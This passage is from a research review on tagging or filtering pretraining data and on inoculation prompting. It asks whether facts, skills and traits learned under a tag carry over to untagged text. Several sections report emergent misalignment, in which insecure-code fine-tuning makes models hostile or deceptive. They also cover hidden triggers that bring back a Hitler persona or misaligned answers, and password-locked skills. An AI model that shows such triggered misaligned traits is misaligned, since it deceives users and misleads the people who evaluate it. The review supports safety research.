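Some of the last drop may come from SafeBeam, a way of choosing words that the researchers designed to go with the token. At each step, the software compares several possible continuations and discards the half that the model rates most likely to be followed by a warning token. The tag therefore affects the output even though it isn't in the prompt, so using SafeBeam differs from simply leaving the tag out. SafeBeam's contribution depends on the model detecting, in untagged text, that unsafe content is coming. The model learned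 to do that from tagged passages, so this would be a small case of a skill transferring from tagged to untagged text.

### Whether tagging preserves more ability than filtering

If no knowledge transferred from tagged documents, a tagged model would be no more capable in untagged contexts than a filtered one. Korbak and colleagues measured general ability by how closely each model's predictions matched GPT-3's, and found that filtering reduced it most on two of the three tasks. Among the models trained on ordinary text, the tagged ones were slightly better than conventionally trained ones at guessing the last word of a passage, while the filtered ones were worse. After fine-tuning on a set of language-understanding tasks, the tagged models again came closest to the conventionally trained ones.

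The results for code support the opposite conclusion. When the models had 100 attempts at each programming problem, filtering was the only method that matched ordinary training, and the tagged model did worse.

Even the favourable results have two other possible explanations. The filter removed whole documents, whereas the tags marked single sentences, so the tagged model's advantage could come from training on the good sentences in the documents that the filter removed. The filtered model was also trained on its remaining documents several times to reach the same number of tokens, so its training text was less varied. A fairer test would filter and tag the same sentences.

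In *Safety Pretraining*, filtering reduced ability very little. The model trained on only the safest text averaged 42.7% on nine standard tests, compared with 42.8% for the model trained on everything. On trivia questions, the scores were 34.6% and 35.2%. These results seem to conflict with the paper's warning about lost factual coverage, although standard tests cover little of the material a safety filter removes. The benchmark table omits the model with warning tokens, but its results would be weak evidence about transfer anyway, because the rewritten documents repeated many of the unsafe facts without tags.

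### Textbooks behind a fixed sentence

*Conditional Language Learning with Context* (2024) comes closer to testing knowledge of facts. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, on medical textbooks. They put the same short text before every passage, computed no loss on that text, and tested the model without it.

They explain the idea with a simple identity. Suppose a document x has a property c, such as being about medicine, that anyone could infer from reading it. Then

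log p(x) = log p(c) + log p(x | c).

Ordinary fine-tuning can improve the model's predictions through either term. Improving the first is often quicker, because expecting medicine everywhere helps with every document at once. If the text before a document already identifies the subject as medicine, the loss includes only the second term, and the model gains nothing by expecting medicine elsewhere.

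The measurements support this. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model assigned medical words a much higher probability of following "The text is about". After fine-tuning with the sentence in front, that probability barely changed, even after several passes through the books. On new text, ordinary fine-tuning greatly improved predictions of the first few words of a medical passage but worsened them for general web text. Fine-tuning with the sentence left predictions of web text almost unchanged. Beyond about the hundredth token of a medical passage, both methods improved predictions equally.

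A random identifier of letters and digits worked about as well as a sentence that mentioned medicine. Given this identifier, the model predicted technical words such as "CPU" before fine-tuning and strongly predicted medical words afterwards. A tag that starts out meaningless can therefore become associated with the topic of its documents during a short fine-tuning run.

To test knowledge, the researchers fine-tuned models on 13 textbooks, one after another, and asked 500 multiple-choice questions on each subject. The table shows average accuracy after the last book, always measured without the added text. The "learned prompt" is a set of ten vectors that the researchers had optimised to make the book's text more predictable.

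| Text in front of each passage | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.5% | 59.2% |
| Nothing | 60.3% | 65.3% |
| A sentence naming the subject | 60.5% | 65.2% |
| A random identifier | 60.1% | 65.2% |
| A learned prompt | 60.7% | 65.6% |

The first row can stand in for a filtered model, since it comes from a model that hadn't yet trained on these copies of the books. The researchers never asked the questions with the added text present, so we have no tagged score and can't calculate a transfer ratio. But we can compare each gain with the gain from ordinary fine-tuning. Models trained with a prefix gained between 97% and 106% as much, and with 6,500 questions, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

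The first toy model predicts this pattern for separate facts that share a tag. The pattern is also good evidence that a prefix alone does not confine facts to contexts that contain it.

However, several features of the experiment made transfer easy. LLaMA-2 had already been trained on a large part of the web, where most textbook facts also appear, so fine-tuning may have strengthened knowledge that the model first learned without tags. All the fine-tuning text had a prefix, so the model never had to distinguish tagged from untagged documents. Each question also came after five worked examples, which made the subject obvious. In a second test, on facts from encyclopedia pages and news, ordinary fine-tuning didn't improve the smaller model's score, so there was no improvement to transfer.

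### Web addresses in front of most of the training text

Gao and colleagues used tags from the beginning of pretraining and on a much larger scale. Their main model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens, with web addresses in front of the documents for the first 90% of training. It averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests without an address in the prompt. An ordinary model trained on the same amount of text averaged 55.7% and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so training with addresses took a third less data. They did only one full run of each kind, but when they repeated the last tenth of the ordinary run with different text, the average varied by only about 0.1 points.

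The more informative result for transfer comes from changing how much plain text the model saw.

| Addresses in training | Average score without an address |
|---|---|
| On no documents | 55.7% |
| On all documents | 50.3% |
| On 90% of documents, mixed with 10% plain text | 56.4% |
| On all documents for the first 90% of training, then none | 56.7% |

A model trained only on documents with addresses lost 5.4 points when the address was missing, but most of its knowledge was still available. Guessing would average roughly 30% on these tests, so the model kept about four fifths of the ordinary model's lead over guessing. The loss was only 2.7 points on easy school science questions, but accuracy on the harder ones dropped nearly to the level of guessing.

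Training on plain text for the final tenth more than made up the loss. This probably helped more by giving the model access to things it already knew than by teaching it new ones, because the ordinary model's average rose only from 55.0% to 55.7% over the last tenth of its training, whereas ending with plain text made a difference of 6.4 points. The plain documents were also different from the ones the model had read with addresses. The model seems to have learned a lot from the documents with addresses that it couldn't fully use without them until it trained on a modest amount of untagged text.

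We can even put together a rough transfer ratio. With an address suited to each test in the prompt, the model's average was 57.2%. In place of a filtered model, we can take the ordinary model after 16 billion tokens, which is the amount of plain text the tagged model saw. It scored 48.7%. The ratio is then

(56.7 − 48.7) / (57.2 − 48.7) = 0.94.

The stand-in is a checkpoint from early in a long training run, and a model whose training was planned to end at 16 billion tokens would probably score higher. If it scored 51%, the ratio would still be 0.92. The greater weakness is that these tests cover common knowledge, which appears on thousands of websites and so also in the plain text. The ratio doesn't measure how well a fact found only in tagged documents would transfer.

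An address had a much larger effect on the model's tone than on its knowledge. Putting 4chan's address in front of questions lowered accuracy on four tests by 0.6 to 2.9 points. The model had presumably learned most of its science from other sites, so it was using that knowledge under an address that rarely accompanied such material. When the model wrote freely after Wikipedia's address, its text was several times less offensive than text an ordinary model wrote without an address. The final plain phase may have taught the model to rely less on addresses when answering questions, but it didn't stop Wikipedia's address from changing the tone.

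### Which tags help, and how narrow they can be

Two studies from the same university looked at why web addresses help. In the first, *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave every page a field for information about its source but left the field empty on a tenth of the pages. They then tested each model with the field empty and with suitable contents.

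| Contents of the field in training | Field empty in the test | Field filled in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7% | not tested |
| Full web address | 47.8% | 48.3% |
| Topic and format | 46.7% | 47.5% |
| Quality score | 46.6% | 47.0% |

Leaving the tag out lowered performance by less than a point in every case. As with Gao's models, some of that small gap may exist because the tag indicates what kind of answer fits.

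Only the address sped up learning. The model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the ordinary model's final score. It had almost no advantage (46.9% against 46.7%) when the prompt contained no worked examples, which fits earlier evidence that models trained with tags benefit more from long prompts. The researchers also tried Gao's schedule, with the plain text at the end, and found no gain over ordinary training, possibly because of differences in data, model and testing software. Topic labels helped steer the model's output, even though they didn't help it learn.

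The second study, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that quality scores and topics do help if they are detailed enough. The first study had used a few whole-number quality scores and 576 combinations of topic and format. When the researchers made the score steps ten times finer, or let a language model describe each page's topic freely, the average with an empty field rose to 47.3%.

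Models trained with full web addresses did better than ordinary models when tested without the addresses. Gao and colleagues also found that full addresses and site names worked about equally well, scoring 56.8% and 56.7%. These results are surprising because the first toy model predicts that narrow tags hide more knowledge than broad ones, and a full address belongs to a single page.

The likely reason is that the tests cover facts that appear on many pages. A model's recall of a fact that occurs under hundreds of addresses can't depend on any one of them, as in the version of the second toy model where a fact appears under several tags. The concern from the toy model still applies to facts that appear on only one page, which these studies didn't test.

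Gao and colleagues also replaced each site's name with a random string and got the same average as with real names. The tags helped the model by marking which documents belong together, and they didn't need to be meaningful.

In the second study, most of the model's attention to a web address went to the opening "https://", which is nearly the same on every page. Training with only the site's name helped, but training with only "https://" did not. The amount of attention a tag receives is therefore a poor guide to how much the model uses it.

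### How low the filtered score can go

The transfer ratio also needs a filtered score, which can be very low for specialised material. To remove documents related to biological weapons, *Deep Ignorance* used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on hazardous biology, then flagged every training document that contained more than two of those terms. One version removed only the flagged documents that a classifier selected, and a stricter version removed them all. The filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. If a tagged model scored well above 25% on such a test without its tag, that would show real transfer, since related text evidently doesn't teach the answers.

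Rathi and Radford removed medical text from the training data and found that their largest filtered models would need about 7,000 times as much computing power to do as well on medical text as unfiltered models. They consider filtering the safer choice as long as safeguards added after pretraining remain unreliable. But they say filtering is hard to get right for information with both good and bad uses, where a developer mainly wants to control which abilities are available to users. Tagging is most attractive in such cases.

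A more recent result suggests that a gap of 7,000 times may overstate how much medical knowledge a model lacks. *DETER* (2026) also used medicine as the unwanted subject, in models with up to 1.03 billion parameters. The largest filtered model matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical research text after fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens of it. That is about the length of one book, which can't contain much of medicine, so some of the original gap must have come from unfamiliar vocabulary and style, which a model can learn quickly.

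*DETER* mainly studies suppression, a method that adds training steps to counteract learning of the unwanted material. Suppression raised the amount of text needed for recovery to 2.09 million tokens, only 0.01% of the model's pretraining text. The researchers trained each model once and measured recovery only by loss.

This affects how to test a tagged model by retraining it. If a tagged model and a filtered model both recover their loss on medical text within 100,000 tokens, the test doesn't show which had kept its knowledge. Asking both models about specific facts that the retraining text doesn't contain would distinguish them much better.

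### The missing three-way comparison

No published study appears to have tested the same facts in all three conditions, with the tag, without the tag and in a filtered model. The table shows which parts of this comparison each study includes.

| Study | Tested with the tag | Tested without the tag | Model without the tagged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | no | yes, using the "good" tag | yes, but no test of the removed facts |
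| *Conditional Language Learning with Context* | no | yes | yes, the model before fine-tuning |
| Gao and colleagues | yes | yes | no |
| Fan and colleagues, first study | yes | yes | no |
| *Safety Pretraining* | no | yes, for harmful requests | yes, for harmful requests |
| Lee and colleagues | yes | yes | no |

The study by Lee and colleagues comes closest to testing disallowed facts, because it compares the model's responses to the same questions about hazardous biology with and without the tag. The multiple-choice results suggested that the model knew the answers to some questions it refused, and a second version of the test with written answers supports this. Without the tag, the model refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions, and answered 5.3% correctly and 6.8% wrongly. It was right on 44% of the questions it answered, almost the same as the original model's 43%. The questions it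 answered may again have been easier than average.

Most of the separation in that study came from the fine-tuning, which trained the model to refuse hazardous questions without the tag and answer them with it. The researchers measured success with a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the model loses accuracy on hazardous questions but keeps it on ordinary virology. The full method scored 0.83, and a version that left the documents untagged and used the tag only in fine-tuning still scored 0.70. So the experiment is better evidence about teaching a model to withhold answers than about the effect of tagging documents.

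The tag also worked only at the start of the model's own answer, where it had appeared in training. When a user typed it into the question, the refusal rate rose slightly, from 86.3% to 88.8%. A researcher who put the tag in the wrong place would get a tagged score far too low, which would make the transfer ratio meaningless.

The researchers also varied the percentage of correct answers in the tagged training data, from 30% to 100%. Training on more correct answers left the model with more hazardous knowledge when the tag was present. Without the tag, models with more of this knowledge were also better at refusing hazardous questions while still answering harmless ones about viruses, with a moderate correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs. Lee and colleagues think that whether the model refuses depends partly on the answer it would otherwise give. If so, the model was using knowledge from the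 tagged context in the untagged one, even though that knowledge never appeared in its answers there.

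## Skills and traits learned under a marker

A model may have read the answer to a factual question only in tagged documents, but skills and propensities are less tied to particular documents. Most skills combine steps that a model practises on many kinds of text, so tagged documents are rarely their only source. Propensities learned from one kind of text can appear in very different contexts, but models also readily learn to show them only when a marker is present.

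### Skills have parts that other documents teach

Suppose a tagged collection describes how AI systems worked out that someone was testing them. Although the name of a particular test may appear nowhere else, working out what a tester can see mostly means reading code, noticing what is odd about a request and reasoning about what somebody else knows. Untagged text such as programming forums and detective stories also gives practice in these skills. If shared mechanisms form first, as in the networks that Saxe and colleagues analysed, training on the tagged reports will mostly adjust mechanisms that untagged inputs also use.

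The same reasoning makes the transfer ratio hard to measure for skills. A filtered model learns many of the same steps from the remaining text, so it may score almost as well as the tagged model. The tagged model can use the skill without the tag, but perhaps only because it didn't need the tagged documents to learn it. A procedure that appears only in the tagged documents, such as an unusual sequence of laboratory steps, is closer to a collection of facts.

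### Which documents a model draws on

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) traced models' answers back to the documents that helped produce them. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million documents from their training text. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 questions in simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line between two points.

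The influence of a document is the change in an answer's log-probability that would result from giving the document more weight in training. Measuring it exactly would mean retraining the model for every document, so the researchers estimated it as

influence = g_A · H⁻¹ g_D.

g_A and g_D are the gradients of the loss on the answer and on the document. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Without H⁻¹, this is the inner product from the one-step formula. Including H⁻¹ shrinks the changes that would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the training text.

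The full matrix is too large to compute, so Ruis and colleagues approximated it using only the parameters of the small networks that follow attention. They checked the method on a fine-tuned model. When they removed the documents the method ranked highest and retrained the model, accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random.

The same documents tended to be influential for mathematical questions of the same type, especially questions about slopes in the larger model. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. In the smaller model, the answer itself appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions and 7.4% of mathematical ones. In the larger model, it appeared for 30% of factual questions and no mathematical ones. The sample contained documents with answers to many of the arithmetic steps, but they weren't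 among the most influential.

Documents explaining how to calculate a slope, in equations or code, were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. If one collection of mathematics were tagged, this procedure would still appear in many other sources. Tagging is more likely to affect a fact that depends on a few documents, because the tag might cover them all.

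The study mainly shows that skills have many sources. None of its documents had tags, so it doesn't show that skills learned from tagged text transfer to untagged text. It does contain some evidence of learning across contexts. JavaScript programs influenced answers that the models worked out in ordinary prose, and the answers to factual questions often appeared in Spanish or Portuguese documents.

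Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that their sample might have missed rare documents that matter more for reasoning, though they think this unlikely. In the larger model, the top-ranked documents held a greater share of the total positive influence for mathematics than for facts, which fits their account less well but may be noise. The questions were also easy, so the results may not extend to skills that only specialists write about.

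### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

Experiments on traits, this literature's term for propensities, resemble tagging more closely. In inoculation prompting, the training examples include an instruction to show the unwanted trait. Developers then leave the instruction out when they use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues fine-tuned models on school mathematics with every answer in Spanish and in capital letters. They put an instruction such as "You always speak in Spanish" in the system prompt, the standing text before a conversation. They then tested the models on general chat requests without that instruction.

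The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B displayed just one of the two traits when the test prompt asked it to be helpful and concise.

| Instruction during training | English in capitals | Spanish in ordinary letters |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 0% |
| Speak Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Use capitals | 0% | 96% |

The model trained with a neutral instruction mostly showed both traits together. Each of the other instructions suppressed the trait it named but not the other trait, although the details depended on the test prompt. For example, when the test prompt didn't ask for concise answers, the model trained with the Spanish instruction wrote English in capitals only 35% of the time.

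Another version marked only the unwanted examples, as a disallowed tag does. Half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and only the Spanish ones carried the instruction. After training, GPT-4.1 answered in French and never in Spanish. When no training examples carried the instruction, it answered in Spanish about 60% of the time.

The method also works on broader traits. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it hostile or deceptive on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this effect by putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3%.

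### Less pressure to change, or a new trigger

Tan and colleagues attribute their results to reduced pressure to generalise. A model given an instruction to speak Spanish already assigns high probability to Spanish words. Its error on them is therefore small, so the training steps are small too, and making Spanish more likely everywhere would reduce the error only a little. In an online discussion of *Inoculation Prompting*, a member of the team behind a parallel project gave a similar explanation, in which the instruction makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training doesn't strengthen the bad behaviour.

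Several results suggest that the instruction has to mean something to the model, as this account implies. For insecure code, an instruction that mentioned hidden errors worked, but a similar one that mentioned only writing code did not. In another experiment, the researchers first taught Qwen that a character named Alice speaks German and another named Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on German answers under the prompt "You are Alice." When prompted as Bob, it still spoke Spanish. When they skipped the first stage, it spoke German as Bob too.

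Meaningless markers can also hold back traits, even though a new tag means nothing at first and so shouldn't reduce the pressure in this way. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026), Riché and Warncke repeated inoculation experiments with irrelevant prompts, including the statement that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise. In some setups, training with a fixed irrelevant prompt partly or fully suppressed traits when the researchers removed the prompt for testing. Even switching from one ordinary system prompt to another between training and testing reduced emergent misalignment.

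In conditionalization, a model learns to show a trait mainly when some feature of its training prompts is present. This can happen with both wanted and unwanted traits. Rewording the instruction thousands of times often restored the wanted trait, but usually brought back some of the unwanted one too. The results varied a good deal. In the experiment with Spanish and capitals, irrelevant prompts made both traits spread more, and each condition had only one training run.

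Both mechanisms probably contribute. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that instructions asking for the trait reduced misalignment more than placebo prompts did. Some of the protection remained even when the test included the instruction. A trigger alone can't explain that, because the model should then have shown the full trait whenever the instruction was present.

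During pretraining, a disallowed tag might start as an irrelevant marker and gain meaning as the model learns what tagged documents have in common. The tag would then reduce the pressure to generalise, much as Alice's name did after the first stage. This is an inference, though the random identifier in the textbook experiments did gain meaning this way.

### Traits that return without the original marker

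A trait that has disappeared from ordinary conversation may still appear under other prompts. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write secure code" could bring out emergent misalignment in an inoculated model, even though the training data showed the opposite behaviour.

In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on harmless personal details that match Hitler's biography, with the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Models trained without this instruction gave Hitler's name as their own in 31% of answers. Of ten models trained with it, seven did so in at most 1% of answers when the test had no system prompt. When the test included the instruction, the rate was nearly 100%.

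Prompts worded like the training instruction could also bring the name back. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never gave the name and others gave it 90% of the time. Models told never to adopt unexpected characters also gave it at substantial rates. With a different training instruction, however, the name returned only under prompts very close to the original, so it is hard to predict how similar a prompt must be to trigger the behavior.

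Features of the training documents can act as a trigger for a trait. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation, without inoculation. In standard tests, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string. A question that resembles the tagged documents could likewise bring out a trait without the tag.

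Training a model on text it would have written itself weakened these triggers in some cases. Under the original instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, and 21.6% after training on another model's wrong answers. In two other models, the effect grew with the loss on the training answers. This matters for tags because people wrote most of the documents that developers would tag, and a model will predict them less accurately than its own output.

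### Untagged examples narrow the trigger

Ordinary inoculation puts the same instruction before every training example, so no example shows how the model should behave without it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) added examples that do, a method they call stratified inoculation.

The experiments used six setups, each with a wanted and an unwanted trait, and models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. One setup combined French with capital letters, and another combined technical vocabulary with harmful financial advice. In the main comparison, 5% of the distinct examples were clean, meaning they showed only the wanted trait. In stratified inoculation, the clean examples were repeated until they filled a quarter of the training run, and were paired with varied prompts. Some prompts were neutral, some were unrelated statements, and others asked for the opposite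 of the unwanted trait or told the model to reject the original instruction. The remaining examples kept the original instruction.

The researchers then measured leakage, the average strength of the unwanted trait under six kinds of prompt that didn't ask for it. These included unrelated prompts, negations such as "You do not give reckless financial advice," and the absence of a system prompt. The table shows leakage on a scale from 0 to 100.

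| Unwanted trait | Ordinary inoculation | Stratified inoculation | Clean examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| Capital letters | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| Harmful financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 |

Stratified inoculation leaked less in every setup and under every kind of prompt. For the three kinds of harmful advice, it leaked most under prompts built like the original instruction, such as "You give thorough financial advice."

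For capital letters, we can calculate a transfer ratio by treating the model trained only on clean examples as the filtered model. The stratified model scored 90.6 when the instruction was present, so its ratio is (5.2 − 2.7)/(90.6 − 2.7), or 0.03. Almost none of this trait transferred to the other prompts. Financial advice transferred much more, so we shouldn't generalize from capital letters to other traits.

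Repeating the clean examples accounts for part of the improvement. To isolate the effect of the prompts, Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained on the same examples without repetition and changed only the prompts on the clean ones. Leakage of capital letters was 31.4 with the original instruction on every example, 28.9 with one neutral prompt on the clean examples and 9.8 with varied prompts. Leakage of financial advice under the same three conditions was 80.5, 61.8 and 44.7. Poetic style, however, leaked more with varied prompts than with the original instruction.

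This effect should help a disallowed tag without special effort, because the untagged part of a pretraining corpus is large and varied. But the effect may also confine things that a developer wants to keep. In a further test with French and capitals, all the examples with the instruction were in French. When the other 10% of examples were also in French, the model scored 69 out of 100 for French under a standard prompt. When those examples showed neither trait, they taught the model not to carry French over, and it scored 2, the same as before fine-tuning.

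### Why details can cross when tendencies don't

These results seem to conflict with the textbook experiments, in which training behind a prefix improved answers to medical questions as much as ordinary training did. The difference probably depends on how much of the text the marker makes predictable.

A marker can account for a general tendency, but it can't supply the details of a fact or a procedure unless it states them. An instruction to speak Spanish might raise the probability of a typical Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.9. The loss on that word then falls from 4.6 to 0.1 before any training, which leaves little to learn. A tag that marks documents about a certain company might raise the probability of its founder's name from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The loss then falls only from 9.2 to 6.9, and the model has to learn the name to reduce it much further. The first toy model makes the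 same distinction between shared and fact-specific content.

The model must therefore learn the details, but its ability to use them without the tag still depends on the cues it uses to recall them. An untagged question about the company still includes its name, which can act as a cue, whereas a tendency like speaking Spanish has no such cue.

The insecure-code experiments show a similar split between a narrow habit and broad misalignment within a single model. When tested without the training instruction, the inoculated models of Tan and colleagues still wrote highly insecure code on new requests like those in the training data, though their broad misalignment had nearly gone. They wrote insecure code less often on other programming problems. The instruction mentioned malice but not insecure code, which may be why the coding habit remained. The requests that resembled the training data also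 supplied a familiar cue for it. Riché and Warncke found less separation with bad medical advice, where fixed inoculation prompts reduced the bad advice itself as well as the broader misalignment.

GPT-4.1 could presumably write insecure code before this training, so the result concerns a narrow habit more than a new skill. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* separates a tendency from an ability more clearly. It uses false claims about greatest common divisors, where a good answer must reject the claim and give the right number. Inoculation rarely led to a genuine correction, and holding back the tendency to agree did not give the model the correct answer.

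If researchers train a model to show a skill only with a password, the skill remains in the model's weights even when the password is missing.

Blum's experiments suggested that leaving some disallowed documents untagged, or tagging some ordinary ones, could help facts transfer. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested the equivalent changes for traits. Replacing 5% of the clean examples with ones that showed the unwanted trait, under the same varied prompts, raised average leakage from 22.4 to 29.7, and replacing a quarter of them raised it to 43.8. Replacing half of the unwanted answers under the original instruction with clean ones lowered leakage slightly, to 20.1. For a developer who wants the facts but not the traits to transfer, tagging some ordinary documents therefore looks safer than leaving disallowed ones untagged, although the leakage experiments measured only traits and each change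 still needs a test on facts.
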